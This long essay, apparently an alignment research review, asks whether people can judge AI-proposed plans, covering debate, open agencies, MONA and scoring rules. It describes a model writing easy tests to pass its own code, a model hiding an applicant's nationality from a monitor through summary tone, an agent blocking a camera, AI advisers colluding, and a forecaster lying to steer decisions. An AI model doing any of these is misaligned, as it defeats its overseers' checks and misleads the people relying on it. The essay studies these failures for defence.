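Hiring a better expert doesn't solve this, because it takes some expertise to tell experts from charlatans. Wentworth makes the same point about money in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*. He writes that Jeff Bezos could probably cure cancer in five years by spending a billion dollars in the right way. But even if someone knows how, Bezos can't tell that person from the thousands who wrongly claim to know, some of them sincerely. Wentworth thinks the best remedy is for the client to learn the subject, and that even partial knowledge helps.

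Debate might help the client, who now hires two experts and pays whichever one exposes the other's faults, but the client still has to understand those faults. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* gives a discouraging example. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how abruptly AI would become far more capable, and people who followed the dispute were confused about which of them was right. If AI systems argue the same way, they will make reasonable points and listeners won't know whether those points are correct. The dispute is weak evidence about the debate game because it was informal and had no judge or prize. But it involved well-informed people arguing about a forecast, and debates over plans often become arguments about forecasts.

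### Whether checking is easier than producing

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks the claim that people couldn't verify such plans is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain." He bases this on practical experience and says he states most of his disagreements without argument. But examples are easy to find. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important paper without being able to write one, and an engineer can test a chip much more easily than design it.

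Christiano also rejects the idea that safety depends on a pivotal act. He expects AI systems to reduce the danger through many contributions, such as safety research and convincing demonstrations of the risk, none of which has to be decisive alone. He expects them to learn skills on smaller tasks with quicker feedback and then combine them in large projects. If so, people would seldom have to approve one enormous plan on a single reading, and Yudkowsky's choice between weak plans and uncheckable ones would matter less.

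A reviewer of Wentworth's 2023 post defends the same principle with an argument about persuasion. If good ideas were no easier to recognise than to invent, someone who made AI safe would have no better chance of convincing others than someone with a false solution. The reviewer doesn't think the world is like that. The argument shows that people recognise true solutions more often than chance, but an AI adviser trained to win arguments might persuade them of false solutions too.

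Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), where he says most of his disagreements with Christiano come from it. He believes that if he closely researched any of the things in his house, such as his keyboard, refrigerator or flip-flops, he would usually find that it made his life worse in some way he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. Wentworth thinks there is almost no chance that Christiano is right on this point, although he still thinks people might succeed in handing most safety research to AI.

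A commenter objected that it is easier to check that a chair is comfortable than to make one. Wentworth replied that a chair can feel fine while it holds his neck at a bad angle, and he finds out only later, when his neck hurts. He agrees that some properties of a product or a plan are easy to check and that people can safely delegate those, but says they don't include everything that matters. For a dangerous AI system, he adds, a single property that people need for survival and can't verify is enough to block the approach.

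Other commenters thought Wentworth had answered the wrong claim, since checking can be hard and still be easier than producing. This seems a fair reading of Christiano, who claimed only that checking is the easier of the two. But a council about to spend $40m needs its check to be good enough, and knowing that writing the plan would have been harder helps it little. One comment makes a similar point with NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Checking is easier than solving within NP almost by definition, but choosing the refrigerator that best serves a person's long-term values isn't in NP, because nobody can write down the test that the right refrigerator would pass.

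### What a check leaves out

The two sides are partly thinking of different things to check. When a program such as Lean accepts a proof, the check covers every consequence of the theorem, including those nobody has thought of, because nothing false can follow from a true theorem. A critic who accepts a plan has checked only the effects that someone thought to raise.

Mathematicians checking by hand accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the error. But the error was in the written proof for any careful reader to find, whereas a plan may not mention the effect that ruins it. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post lists zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil among the ideas that looked good until people had built them, sold them and run into problems they hadn't recognised, which in some cases took decades.

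We can therefore infer little about how much a check misses from how easy it is. Suppose a plan has ten flaws, a critic independently has a 90% chance of noticing each one, and the planner repairs every flaw the critic reports. The critic may do a hundredth of the planner's work, as Christiano would expect, yet the repaired plan will be free of all ten flaws only about 35% of the time. That may still be a great improvement, and it would be good enough for most plans, but not for one in which any of the flaws could be fatal.

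*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* takes a position between the two sides. It argues that some research is easier to evaluate because experiments give feedback or formal methods apply, and it is more optimistic about automating that research first and using it to help with conceptual research. A plan can be divided in the same way. The town can test a short stretch of wall in a wave tank or grow the shellfish in an enclosed pond, and the debaters can then argue from the results. It can't run a 30-year trial on an open coast before the vote. *AGI Ruin* is most persuasive about plans that depend on effects that can't be tested in advance, and Christiano's reply is most persuasive about the rest.

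*Can we safely automate alignment research* offers some reassurance, since many industries face similar evaluation problems and will put a lot of effort into solving them. The reassurance is limited because a bad evaluation in another industry may do less harm.

### What a few wrong verdicts can cost

Debate is a method of training, so a wrong verdict can both let a bad plan through and mislead the debaters about what to propose next. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who have to learn from the verdicts as they go, when some of those verdicts are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had left the case of wrong judgments open. Each round has five steps.

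1. A question with a yes-or-no answer arrives.
2. The first debater predicts the answer.
3. The debaters exchange a fixed number of arguments.
4. The judge gives a verdict on the exchange.
5. The next question arrives, and nobody has told the debaters whether the prediction was right.

The right answer is the one that a debater could defend against every possible counterargument before a judge who makes no errors. The debaters don't know in advance which arguments will convince the judge, only that the judge is one of a known set of possible judges. So even an accurate verdict on their exchange doesn't reveal the right answer, because the wrong side can win if nobody raises the decisive argument.

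Lechner and colleagues count a mistake whenever the prediction in step 2 is wrong. Let *d* be the number of mistakes the best fixed strategy makes in the worst case when the judge never errs, and let *k* be the number of wrong verdicts. They prove that for every *d* there is a set of possible judges for which any strategy can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*.

Their example is abstract but applies naturally to plans. Suppose the same sea wall design is reviewed repeatedly. There are 40 possible objections to it, of which either none or exactly one is fatal. A judge who makes no errors will recognise the fatal objection on hearing it. In each round, the debaters predict whether the design is sound and then put two objections to the judge.

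After 20 rounds the debaters have raised all 40 objections and know the answer. Until then they can alternate between predicting "sound" and "unsound", which leads to at most ten mistakes, so *d* is ten. Now suppose the judge might wrongly dismiss the fatal objection the first five times it is raised. The debaters then have to raise every objection six times to be sure that none is fatal, which takes 120 rounds and can lead to 60 mistakes if they keep alternating. A cleverer strategy might avoid some of the 50 extra mistakes, but the total would still grow in proportion to *d* times *k*.

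Wrong feedback does much less harm in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the supposed right answer after every prediction. If *k* of those answers are false, the best methods make at most about *k* mistakes, plus a term that grows with the square root of *k* and a fixed term for learning the subject. Over a long run, if 1% of the answers are false, the learner will make mistakes little more than 1% of the time. A learner who sees only verdicts on debates may keep making mistakes at several times the judge's error rate, and the multiple can grow with *d*.

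Lechner and colleagues also show that the number of mistakes grows at most in proportion to the number of wrong verdicts. Their method runs 4*k* copies of a good learner and predicts whatever most of them predict. In each round one copy, picked at random, chooses the arguments and learns from the verdict, so each wrong verdict can mislead only one copy. If the majority is wrong, at least 2*k* copies are wrong, and at least *k* of these have never received a wrong verdict. The copy picked therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of being one of these *k* and making one of the *d* mistakes it can make. The copies can make at most 4*kd* such mistakes in total, so the majority makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average.

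The lower bound is a worst-case result. It shows that learning is this fragile for some sets of possible judges, but it doesn't show that this is true of human judges, and nobody has measured *d* for a council or any other real judge. The theorems also cover only questions with two possible answers, one of them right. Lechner and colleagues suggest that an answer could stand for the desired action in a given state of the world. Deciding whether to build a wall would fit that form, but choosing among many plans would require extending the proof.

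Their debaters cooperate to learn the right answers, unlike the rivals in the 2018 game. The lower bound still applies to rivals, because they are also a pair of debaters following some strategy. Rivalry can also make learning worse. Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while rivals who each guard against their own worst case can keep answering the same easy question wrongly half the time. The first debater can't avoid losing half the debates on some harder questions, so guessing at random on the easy one doesn't worsen its worst case, and it has no reason to learn the answer.

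If Yudkowsky and Wentworth are right about judges, wrong verdicts on plans will be common and *k* will keep growing as training continues. The low-stakes argument would also be weaker, because it relies on retraining to correct a system before its small errors add up, and retraining uses the same judge's verdicts. In the wall example, the town would rely on the debaters' predictions in all the extra rounds needed to rule out a fatal flaw.

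## The view that a good choice matters more than a true answer

Yudkowsky and Wentworth ask whether a judge can work out what a plan will do. Someone can concede that judges often can't and still value critique, because people can choose well between plans without knowing everything about them. On this view, critique succeeds if people pick the better plan given what they could foresee, even if nobody has established that any particular claim is true.

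A debate can support a good choice without giving a precise answer. In the sea wall example, the council should buy out the homes if the wall would fail in more than 10% of major floods. Suppose the debaters never agree on the failure rate, but they convince the council that it lies between 12% and 25%. That is a vague estimate, but it is enough for the council to choose the buyout, which is better at every rate in that range.

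A good choice can also turn out badly. There is a 70% chance that no major flood comes in the next 30 years, in which case the town will have moved 200 families out of homes that would have stayed dry. The council would still have chosen well, given what it knew.

### Open agencies

In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposes a way of organising AI systems that fits this view. He observes that discussions of dangerous AI usually imagine a single agent that has its own goals, makes its plans internally and carries them out. He argues for dividing the work instead.

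1. People describe a goal to several AI models, which propose a variety of plans.
2. Other AI systems compare and criticise the plans.
3. People choose a plan with the help of these criticisms and discard the rest.
4. Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, and answer for the results.
5. Independent systems monitor progress, and people revise the plan.

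His everyday example is travel planning, where an AI system suggests trips, a person chooses one, and the system then only has to make the reservations. He thinks the same pattern suits building a factory or developing a drug. He sees no problem with using a single agent for fast, narrow tasks such as driving. He divides the work by role, so a very capable model could fill any of the roles.

Nobody in this arrangement has to prove that a plan will work. Critics make a bad choice less likely, and budgets limit the loss if one is made anyway. If the council first releases $2m for a test section of the wall, a mistaken approval costs at most $2m. Releasing money in stages works less well for plans that are hard to divide, since a town that stops halfway has spent $20m on a wall that the sea can go around.

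A reader of Drexler's post doubted that choosing among proposals contributes much. If the council picks one plan out of eight, its choice conveys three bits of information about what it wants, the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers. Even a choice among four billion plans would convey only 32 bits, or four bytes, while a serious plan contains thousands of bytes. Nearly all of the plan's content therefore comes from the system that wrote it. The reader suggested instead comparing two proposals at a time and feeding the result back to the planner, which would convey about two billion bits over four billion proposals. The calculation is a good reason to let critics change plans as well as reject them.

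### Inspecting the plan instead of the planner

Drexler thinks dividing the work also makes plans easier to inspect. An agent that plans and acts by itself can leave its plan in its activations, the internal numbers a neural network computes, which people can't read directly. If one system writes a plan and another carries it out, the plan has to pass between them in a form the second system can follow. Drexler adds, with caveats, that people may be able to follow it too, and that they can reject a poorly explained plan.

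This lets people read the plan, but it doesn't show why the planner proposed it. The council can see that the wall will stand on sand, but not whether the planner chose that site to save money or to make the wall fail. Another reader of the post argued that people would also have to examine the planner's activations for signs of deception, whatever the architecture. They also noted that a single agent could write out its plans and work within a budget.

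In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler agrees that people may not be able to interpret the messages AI systems send one another, even when those messages are in human language. He expects that capable systems could explain the messages to people, but thinks it unwise to rely on this.

The planner's motives matter less in choosing a plan than they might seem to. Building a wall on sand is a bad idea whether the planner is careless or malicious, and a critic who knows about foundations can say so without examining the planner. Motives matter more when no critic knows to look for the flaw, because evidence that the planner is trying to deceive people may then be the only warning.

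### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, doubts that dividing the work avoids the hard part of making AI safe. He thinks the hard part is that a system's abilities may suddenly become general while the training that made it safe fails to keep up. His objection was to an earlier proposal, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which described advanced AI as a collection of services. He expects that either the separate systems will lack whatever makes general intelligence powerful, and so be unable to do anything that matters, or one of them will have enough of it to pose the whole problem by itself.

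Drexler replies that Soares has mistaken his argument, which doesn't assume that the systems must be limited. He claims that even superintelligent systems would find it hard to collude if people set them up in fairly natural ways. Their conspiracies, like those among people, are more likely to fail with more participants, and developers can deliberately make the systems different from one another.

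If Drexler is right, a dangerous planner is tolerable because it only proposes plans, and equally capable critics have no reason to protect it. The disagreement is therefore about whether the systems would collude. One commenter granted that in some possible set of 20 superintelligent systems, one would betray the others, but doubted that the betrayal would necessarily help people. Another, Adam Jermyn, thought that copies of the same model were reasonably likely to collude and that nobody knew how to prevent it. Drexler insists that he claims only that some arrangements work, so examples of arrangements that fail don't refute him. Jermyn found this standard unhelpful for deciding which approaches to pursue.

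Drexler's argument supports using two different models for debate, whereas Irving and colleagues suggest two copies of one model. It would be harder for different models to collude, but one could be stronger than the other.

### Approval in advance

An open agency can rely on people's foresight when they choose a plan, and developers can also rely on it when they train the system that writes the plan. In 2014 Christiano described "approval-directed agents", which take the action their overseer would rate most highly instead of the one that would best achieve some goal. An agent whose only goal is to get the wall built might hide a bad soil survey, but an approval-directed agent wouldn't if its overseer would disapprove on learning about it.

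*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar idea into a training method and tests it at Google DeepMind. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it, and especially hacks that take several steps, where no single step would be enough. Suppose an AI system first writes the inspection tests for the sea wall and then designs a wall to pass them. It could write tests that are correct but easy, and its design would pass them honestly, but the town would end up with a weak wall.

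Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this, because it trains a system to choose the action that maximises the reward for this step plus the expected rewards for all later steps. Easy tests pay off later, when the design passes. The name MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Under MONA, the system chooses the action that maximises

*r*<sup>I</sup> + *r*<sup>A</sup>,

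where *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The later rewards themselves don't count. The system still learns to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Easy tests earn it nothing extra unless the overseer thinks that easy tests are useful.

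So the overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack, as long as they see no particular merit in the step that sets it up.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards.

The first resembles the inspection example. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests and poor code that passed them. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model, which did better on a separate set of good tests. The pattern appeared across ten training runs with each method. But the researchers had to start from a model told to be a "bad programmer", because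 Gemini already coded too well to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected what it learned.

In the second environment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but their finances only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the monitor did not catch. Given two applications that were identical except that one woman was Welsh and the other English, it described the English woman's finances more doubtfully. It scored higher than a model that ignored nationality could, and its scores fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The MONA model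 scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the swap did not affect its scores.

The monitor may have had little effect here. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinarily trained model still hid it. They suspect that Gemini was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent earned one point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 points for every step. The game ended when a camera detected a block going in. By blocking the camera with one block, the agent could score with both. The second point was worth up to 100 extra steps, so an agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one block and stopped. When the researchers added random errors to the approval signal, an agent that looked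 only one step ahead did worse. But even with large errors, the researchers could find a planning horizon long enough for the agent to do the task well and too short for it to learn the hack.

These results show that the method can work as intended, but the researchers designed the environments to produce the problem. The language models took only two steps per task, and the approval came from fixed rules, other models or a calculation. No human overseer had to estimate whether a step in a plan was a good idea, as a town council would.

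### Why approval should ignore results

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on what actually happens afterwards. In the loan environment, they tested approval based on results by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and using its reward as the approval for the first step. The hidden use of nationality came back, because the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to the profitable decision.

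The same problem can arise when overseers seek better forecasts. Suppose they ask a prediction market, where traders earn money by forecasting accurately, how useful a loan summary will be. A trader who spots the hidden nationality will correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the method is illegitimate. The accurate forecast would then lead the overseers to approve a hack.

Refusing to look at results also has drawbacks. Other researchers have proposed showing overseers simulated outcomes to stop systems from winning approval by telling people what they want to hear. Telling people what they want to hear is a single-step hack, which MONA does not prevent. A MONA system still has an incentive to make the overseer think an action will turn out well. Farquhar and colleagues would combine MONA with methods for overseeing single steps, and debate is one candidate. The critic would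 then have to keep the planner from overselling the next step.

MONA also does not guarantee that a system won't plan a hack, because it removes only the incentive that training provides. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that a system can pick up its own goals in training and pursue them even if no reward ever encouraged it to plan ahead.

### What foresight costs

A system that learns only plans whose value its overseer can see will miss some excellent ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that top players at first thought was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think it would have been hard, if not impossible, to get such a move from a system trained with MONA, and they expect MONA systems to earn less measured reward than ordinary ones almost by definition.

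Systems trained with MONA can outperform their overseers. Suppose an engineer can judge accurately how well she would finish a wall from any point. A system that always takes the step from which she would finish best will do at least as well as she would working alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the approval reflects how a perfect planner would finish, MONA finds the best possible plan.

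Yudkowsky claims that people can check only weak plans. MONA largely accepts this limit and trains a system to stay within it. A council that couldn't see why the shellfish would stay put would not approve the shellfish reef, even if the reef would have protected the town for an eighth of the price. Whether the council should regret this depends on how many of the plans it can't understand are brilliant and how many are disasters.

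Farquhar and colleagues think MONA's drawbacks outweigh its benefits for today's systems. They advise developers to watch for reward hacking and correct it, and to reserve MONA for more capable systems or for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable. They also say that each step must be too small to do unacceptable harm on its own. That requirement, like the low-stakes condition, is a poor fit for a vote that commits $40m at once.

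### Advisers with interests of their own

MONA is designed to keep a planner from having reasons to mislead its overseer. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) instead assume that every adviser has such reasons, and ask when a person can still choose well.

In their model, a user has to pick an action, and the best choice depends on facts she doesn't fully know. Several AI advisers each know things she doesn't, and each wants to steer her choice toward its own ends. The advisers first commit to a way of conversing, much as a company fixes an AI model before releasing it. The user sees how each adviser behaves, talks to each separately, updates her beliefs and acts. The question is how well she does at equilibrium.

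This fits plans better than the original debate game does in one respect, because the advisers, like Yudkowsky's two conspirators, care about what happens after people accept a plan.

Their main condition is that some weighted mix of the advisers' preferences comes close to the user's own. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the benefit to the user, between 0 and 1, of action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let *U*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*, *y*) be the benefit to adviser *i*. There must be weights *w*<sub>*i*</sub>, none of them negative and adding up to one, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every set of facts

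|Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*U*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε.

The smaller ε is, the closer the mix. The user doesn't need to know the weights, which only have to exist.

Suppose the council has two advisers who both want what is best for the town, but each has a sponsor. The adviser sponsored by a construction firm gets an extra 0.2 if the town builds the wall, and the one sponsored by a property firm gets an extra 0.2 if the town buys out the homes. Neither can be trusted alone. But the average of their preferences is the town's benefit plus 0.1 whichever plan wins, and adding the same constant to both plans doesn't affect the choice. Apart from that constant, the average matches the town's benefit exactly, so ε is zero.

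Suppose the wall is worth 0.7 to the town and the buyout 0.5, but the council is leaning towards the buyout. The wall's adviser would get 0.5 from the buyout and 0.9 from the wall, so it has good reason to present the evidence. If the buyout were the better plan, the other adviser would have the same reason to speak up.

The condition fails when the advisers share an interest that the user lacks. Suppose the town has two more options. It could restore a salt marsh, which is worth 0.6 and has no sponsor, or it could build half a wall and buy out half the homes, which is worth 0.55 and gives each adviser half of its bonus. Each adviser gets 0.65 from the split plan and 0.6 from the marsh, so neither gains by pointing out that the marsh is better for the town. The closest possible mix now has an ε of 0.05. A third adviser, sponsored by a firm that restores marshes, would make the mix exact again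 and would have reason to recommend the marsh.

### Three guarantees about the user's benefit

Collina and colleagues compare the user's benefit with what she would get from a single adviser that wanted exactly what she wants. They prove three results that hold at every equilibrium.

The first assumes that a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to her best action, for example by passing on everything it knows. She then loses at most 2ε by relying on the misaligned advisers. The proof generalises the story of the wall. Any adviser could switch to conversing as a perfectly aligned one would, and the user would then do at least as well as with an aligned adviser. The outcome would be the same whichever adviser switched. At equilibrium no adviser gains by switching, so the weighted mix of their benefits doesn't rise either. The mix is within ε of the user's benefit both before and after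 the switch, so she would gain at most 2ε from it.

The second result covers a user who can learn only roughly how good each action is. In every round of conversation she must honestly report how good she currently expects each action to be, and at the end she must choose with some randomness, favouring the actions that look better. The result also assumes that what she knows and what the advisers know largely overlap, so that learning one makes the other less useful. Her benefit then comes close to what she would get if she also knew everything the advisers know. She loses 2ε, plus a little through the randomness and a little through errors in her estimates, which shrink as the conversation gets longer.

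The published bound on those errors is too loose to be useful in practice. With two possible actions and a rule whose randomness loses her up to 0.035, she would need more than 10<sup>26</sup> rounds of conversation to bring the bound down to 0.13. Real conversations may do far better, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

In the third result, the user instead evaluates the advisers beforehand and then talks only to the one that would benefit her most on average. This needs no assumption about what an aligned adviser could teach her, and she again loses at most 2ε. A hospital might do this by trying several medical AI systems before signing a contract with one. A town that will build one sea wall has much less evidence for choosing an adviser, unless it can judge the advisers by how they handled similar decisions elsewhere.

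All three results are about choosing an action, so unlike most of debate's theorems they apply directly to plans.

### Whether real advisers come close enough

The guarantees depend on how closely the mix matches the user's preferences. Collina and colleagues give one reason to expect a close match. If developers all aim at the user's preferences and miss in random directions, their errors will tend to cancel out. Their formula implies that with ten possible actions, 100 possible sets of facts and a 5% chance of failure, about 530 advisers are enough to bring ε down to 0.1. But this assumes that the errors are independent. Models trained on similar data by similar methods probably share many errors, and averaging doesn't remove those.

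Collina and colleagues also measured how closely mixes of AI preferences match a target. In the first experiment, a language model told to act as an ordinary person with common sense scored 1,000 ethical scenarios, and these scores stood in for the user's preferences. The advisers were 100 versions of a model with differently worded instructions. The average squared difference from the user's scores was about 52% lower for the best weighted mix than for the best single adviser.

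For films, the target was the average rating from real viewers. The best weighted mix of the 100 advisers had about 71% less error than the best single adviser, but a simple average of all 100 did worse than that adviser. The researchers found the best weights by fitting to known ratings. In a competition between advisers, good weights would have to exist, but nobody would have to find them. The results were similar when the advisers had very different characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst for ethics, or fans of different genres for films.

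The opinion polls were a harder test because the targets were individual people. The researchers took Pew Research Center survey answers on topics such as race, gender and climate, and tried to match 50 randomly chosen respondents on each topic with mixes of nine language models. The best mixes, whose weights could add up to any total, consistently matched people better than the best single model did, and adding models generally improved the match.

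These experiments support the idea that a mix can be closer to a person than any of its parts. They provide less evidence about how small ε is, because they measured average error, while the theorems concern the largest gap for any relevant action and set of facts. An adviser pool could match a council well on 99 plans and badly on the hundredth, which might be the one the council chooses.

In a separate simulation, five or six advisers competed to be the one the user would rely on. They took turns improving their offers to the user, which the researchers liken to debate. The problems were small and artificial, with up to nine actions. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts and often better. Most of the simulated markets improved markedly when a second adviser joined the first.

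### A good choice built on a false statement

Collina and colleagues guarantee the user's expected benefit, which is an average over all the situations she might face. They don't guarantee that she will choose well in each one, or that anything an adviser says is true.

In the town's case, suppose the wall would really fail in 20% of major floods and an adviser says 40%. The adviser has lied, but the council loses nothing because it would buy out the homes at either figure. If the judge accepts 40%, a debate meant to find the failure rate has failed, but a critique meant to help the council choose has still succeeded.

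Even under the lower standard, the user still has to draw the right conclusions from what she hears, and the model assumes that she and the advisers start from the same correct probabilities. A council that knows about walls and floods might come reasonably close to this, but one that has never heard of engineered shellfish would not, so the theorems don't answer Yudkowsky's worry about plans that rest on facts people don't know. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their model is highly stylised and that real participants may be unable to work out their best strategies. They also treat the user as having a single set of preferences, but a town whose people disagree about leaving their homes doesn't have one.

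Other people can also rely on a true answer in a way that they can't rely on a good choice. The false figure of 40% did no harm in the town's vote, but the next town along the coast has much cheaper homes to protect and a higher break-even rate. If that town relied on the figure, it might decide against a wall that it should build.

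## Outcomes of rejected plans are never observed

If the town buys out the homes, nobody will ever discover that the figure of 40% was false, because there will be no wall and so no record of how often it fails. The next town along the coast will only be able to look up how the buyout turned out.

### What the town can learn afterwards

In the 1970s the statistician Donald Rubin described the effect of an action as the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would happen if they didn't. Only one of these outcomes ever occurs. Paul Holland, in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), called this the fundamental problem of causal inference and described two ways around it. A scientist can assume that two cases are similar enough to stand in for each other, as two samples of the same metal usually are. Or a statistician can give up on measuring the effect in a single case and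 compare averages over many cases, ideally after choosing at random which of them get the treatment. Averaging works for a drug trial with 1,000 patients, but not for a town that votes once on a plan for its only coast.

Even if the council builds the wall, it will probably learn little over the next 30 years about how likely the wall is to fail in a major flood. There is a 70% chance that no such flood comes in that time. Suppose one does come, and the council had thought the debater who put the chance of failure at 20% and the debater who put it at 5% equally likely to be right. If the wall holds, the council should raise its confidence in the 5% figure only from 50% to about 54%, because the wall would probably have held in either case. The council would learn much more from a failure, but even if the true rate is 20%, the chance that a flood comes and the wall fails is only 6%.

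### The defendants that judges kept in jail

Missing outcomes can hide large errors even when people make the same kind of decision thousands of times. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Court records show whether released defendants came back for their hearings, but nobody learns whether the jailed defendants would have come back if released.

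*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) covers about 555,000 bail decisions from 2008 to 2013, in which judges released roughly three-quarters of the defendants. To find out whether an algorithm would have chosen better than the judges, the researchers trained one on the released defendants to predict who would miss court. But when the algorithm would have released someone a judge had jailed, there was no outcome to check. Using the outcomes of released defendants with similar files was risky, because a judge may notice things in the courtroom that the file leaves out.

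Cases reached the judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The researchers used both facts.

1. They took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, since they knew those outcomes.
2. They let the algorithm jail some of these people, riskiest first, until it had jailed as large a share of defendants as the stricter judges did.
3. They compared how many of the people still free missed court with the figure for the stricter judges.

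This comparison doesn't require filling in missing outcomes, because the algorithm only adds people to the jail and a person in jail can't miss court. The algorithm did better than the stricter judges. A broader simulation suggested that it could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed dates. These larger figures are less certain because the researchers had to fill in missing outcomes using similar defendants. The observed outcomes alone showed one error by the judges. They released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm rated in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to return to court.

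The method needs many similar decisions and several judges of differing strictness, so it can't help a council with one coast. It might help developers who train AI systems by debate. They could randomly assign comparable small plans, such as pump repairs, to different judges and deliberately make some judges stricter. The outcomes of plans that only the lenient judges accept would then show what the strict judges wrongly reject.

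### A verdict needs no outcome, but a check on the judge does

Debaters can be trained without knowing the outcomes of rejected plans, because their reward is the judge's verdict. In this respect, training them on plans for sea walls is no harder than training them on questions about prime numbers. MONA even excludes outcomes from the reward by design.

Verdicts in debates over plans are hard to check. When Irving and colleagues tested debate on handwritten digits, they had the labels and could count the honest debater's wins. To do the same for plans, researchers would have to know how both plans turned out, and they can observe at most one of those outcomes.

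The outcomes developers see can also mislead them. Suppose a judge must decide on 100 plans, 50 of which are good. One judge accepts 30 good plans and 10 bad ones, so it decides 70 cases correctly. A second judge accepts 9 good plans and 1 bad one, so it decides 58 correctly. Someone who looks only at the accepted plans sees a success rate of 75% for the first judge and 90% for the second, and will prefer the less accurate judge. If developers then retrain the judge on its visible mistakes, they will correct it for accepting bad plans but never for rejecting good ones. It will probably become more cautious, and debaters who want its approval will learn to propose timid plans.

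### How a forecaster can gain by lying

Developers could at least use the outcomes that do occur, by paying forecasters for accuracy. For events the forecaster can't influence, such as tomorrow's weather, economists can do this with a scoring rule, which gives the forecaster a number that depends on the forecast and on what then happens. A rule is strictly proper if forecasters expect a better score from reporting exactly what they believe than from any other report. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that paying $5 for every forecast gives forecasters no reason to lie, but also no reason to be accurate.

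The logarithmic score, a standard example, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and a score closer to zero is better. Someone who believes an event has a 50% chance expects a score of −0.69 if they say 50% and −0.92 if they say 20%.

This breaks down when the forecast influences which outcome will be observed and scored. *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) gives a simple example, which *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) takes as its starting point. Plan A succeeds 50% of the time and plan B 25% of the time. A forecaster who knows this states a chance of success for each plan. The decision maker carries out whichever plan looks better and scores only the forecast for that plan.

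If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker picks A, and the expected score is

0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

If the forecaster says 20% for A and tells the truth about B, the decision maker picks B, and the expected score is

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56.

The lie raises the expected score and halves the chance of success. It also goes undetected, because the forecast for B was accurate and nobody will test the forecast for A.

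The forecaster prefers B only because B is easier to predict, and strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the outcome is closer to certain. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker consults one forecaster and always takes the plan that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule makes honesty the forecaster's best strategy. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designer doesn't have to specify which outcomes are good.

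The same thing could happen to the town. Suppose the council scores a forecaster on whether the town suffers serious flood damage in the next 30 years, and the wall would fail in 20% of major floods. The chance of damage is 30% after a buyout, since any major flood damages what remains, and 6% with the wall. The buyout is the better plan because its damage would be a tenth as large. But an honest forecaster expects a score of −0.61 if the council chooses the buyout and −0.23 if it chooses the wall. The forecaster can therefore improve the expected score by claiming that a flood after a buyout would do $30m of damage instead of $10m. The council then builds the wall, so the $30m estimate can never be tested.

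An AI system might never learn such a trick if it trained only on forecasts of past events. Hudson lists several ways it could still use one. The system might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Developers might keep whichever versions score best without checking how they do it. Or a system trained only on past events might behave differently once it detects that its forecasts affect events.

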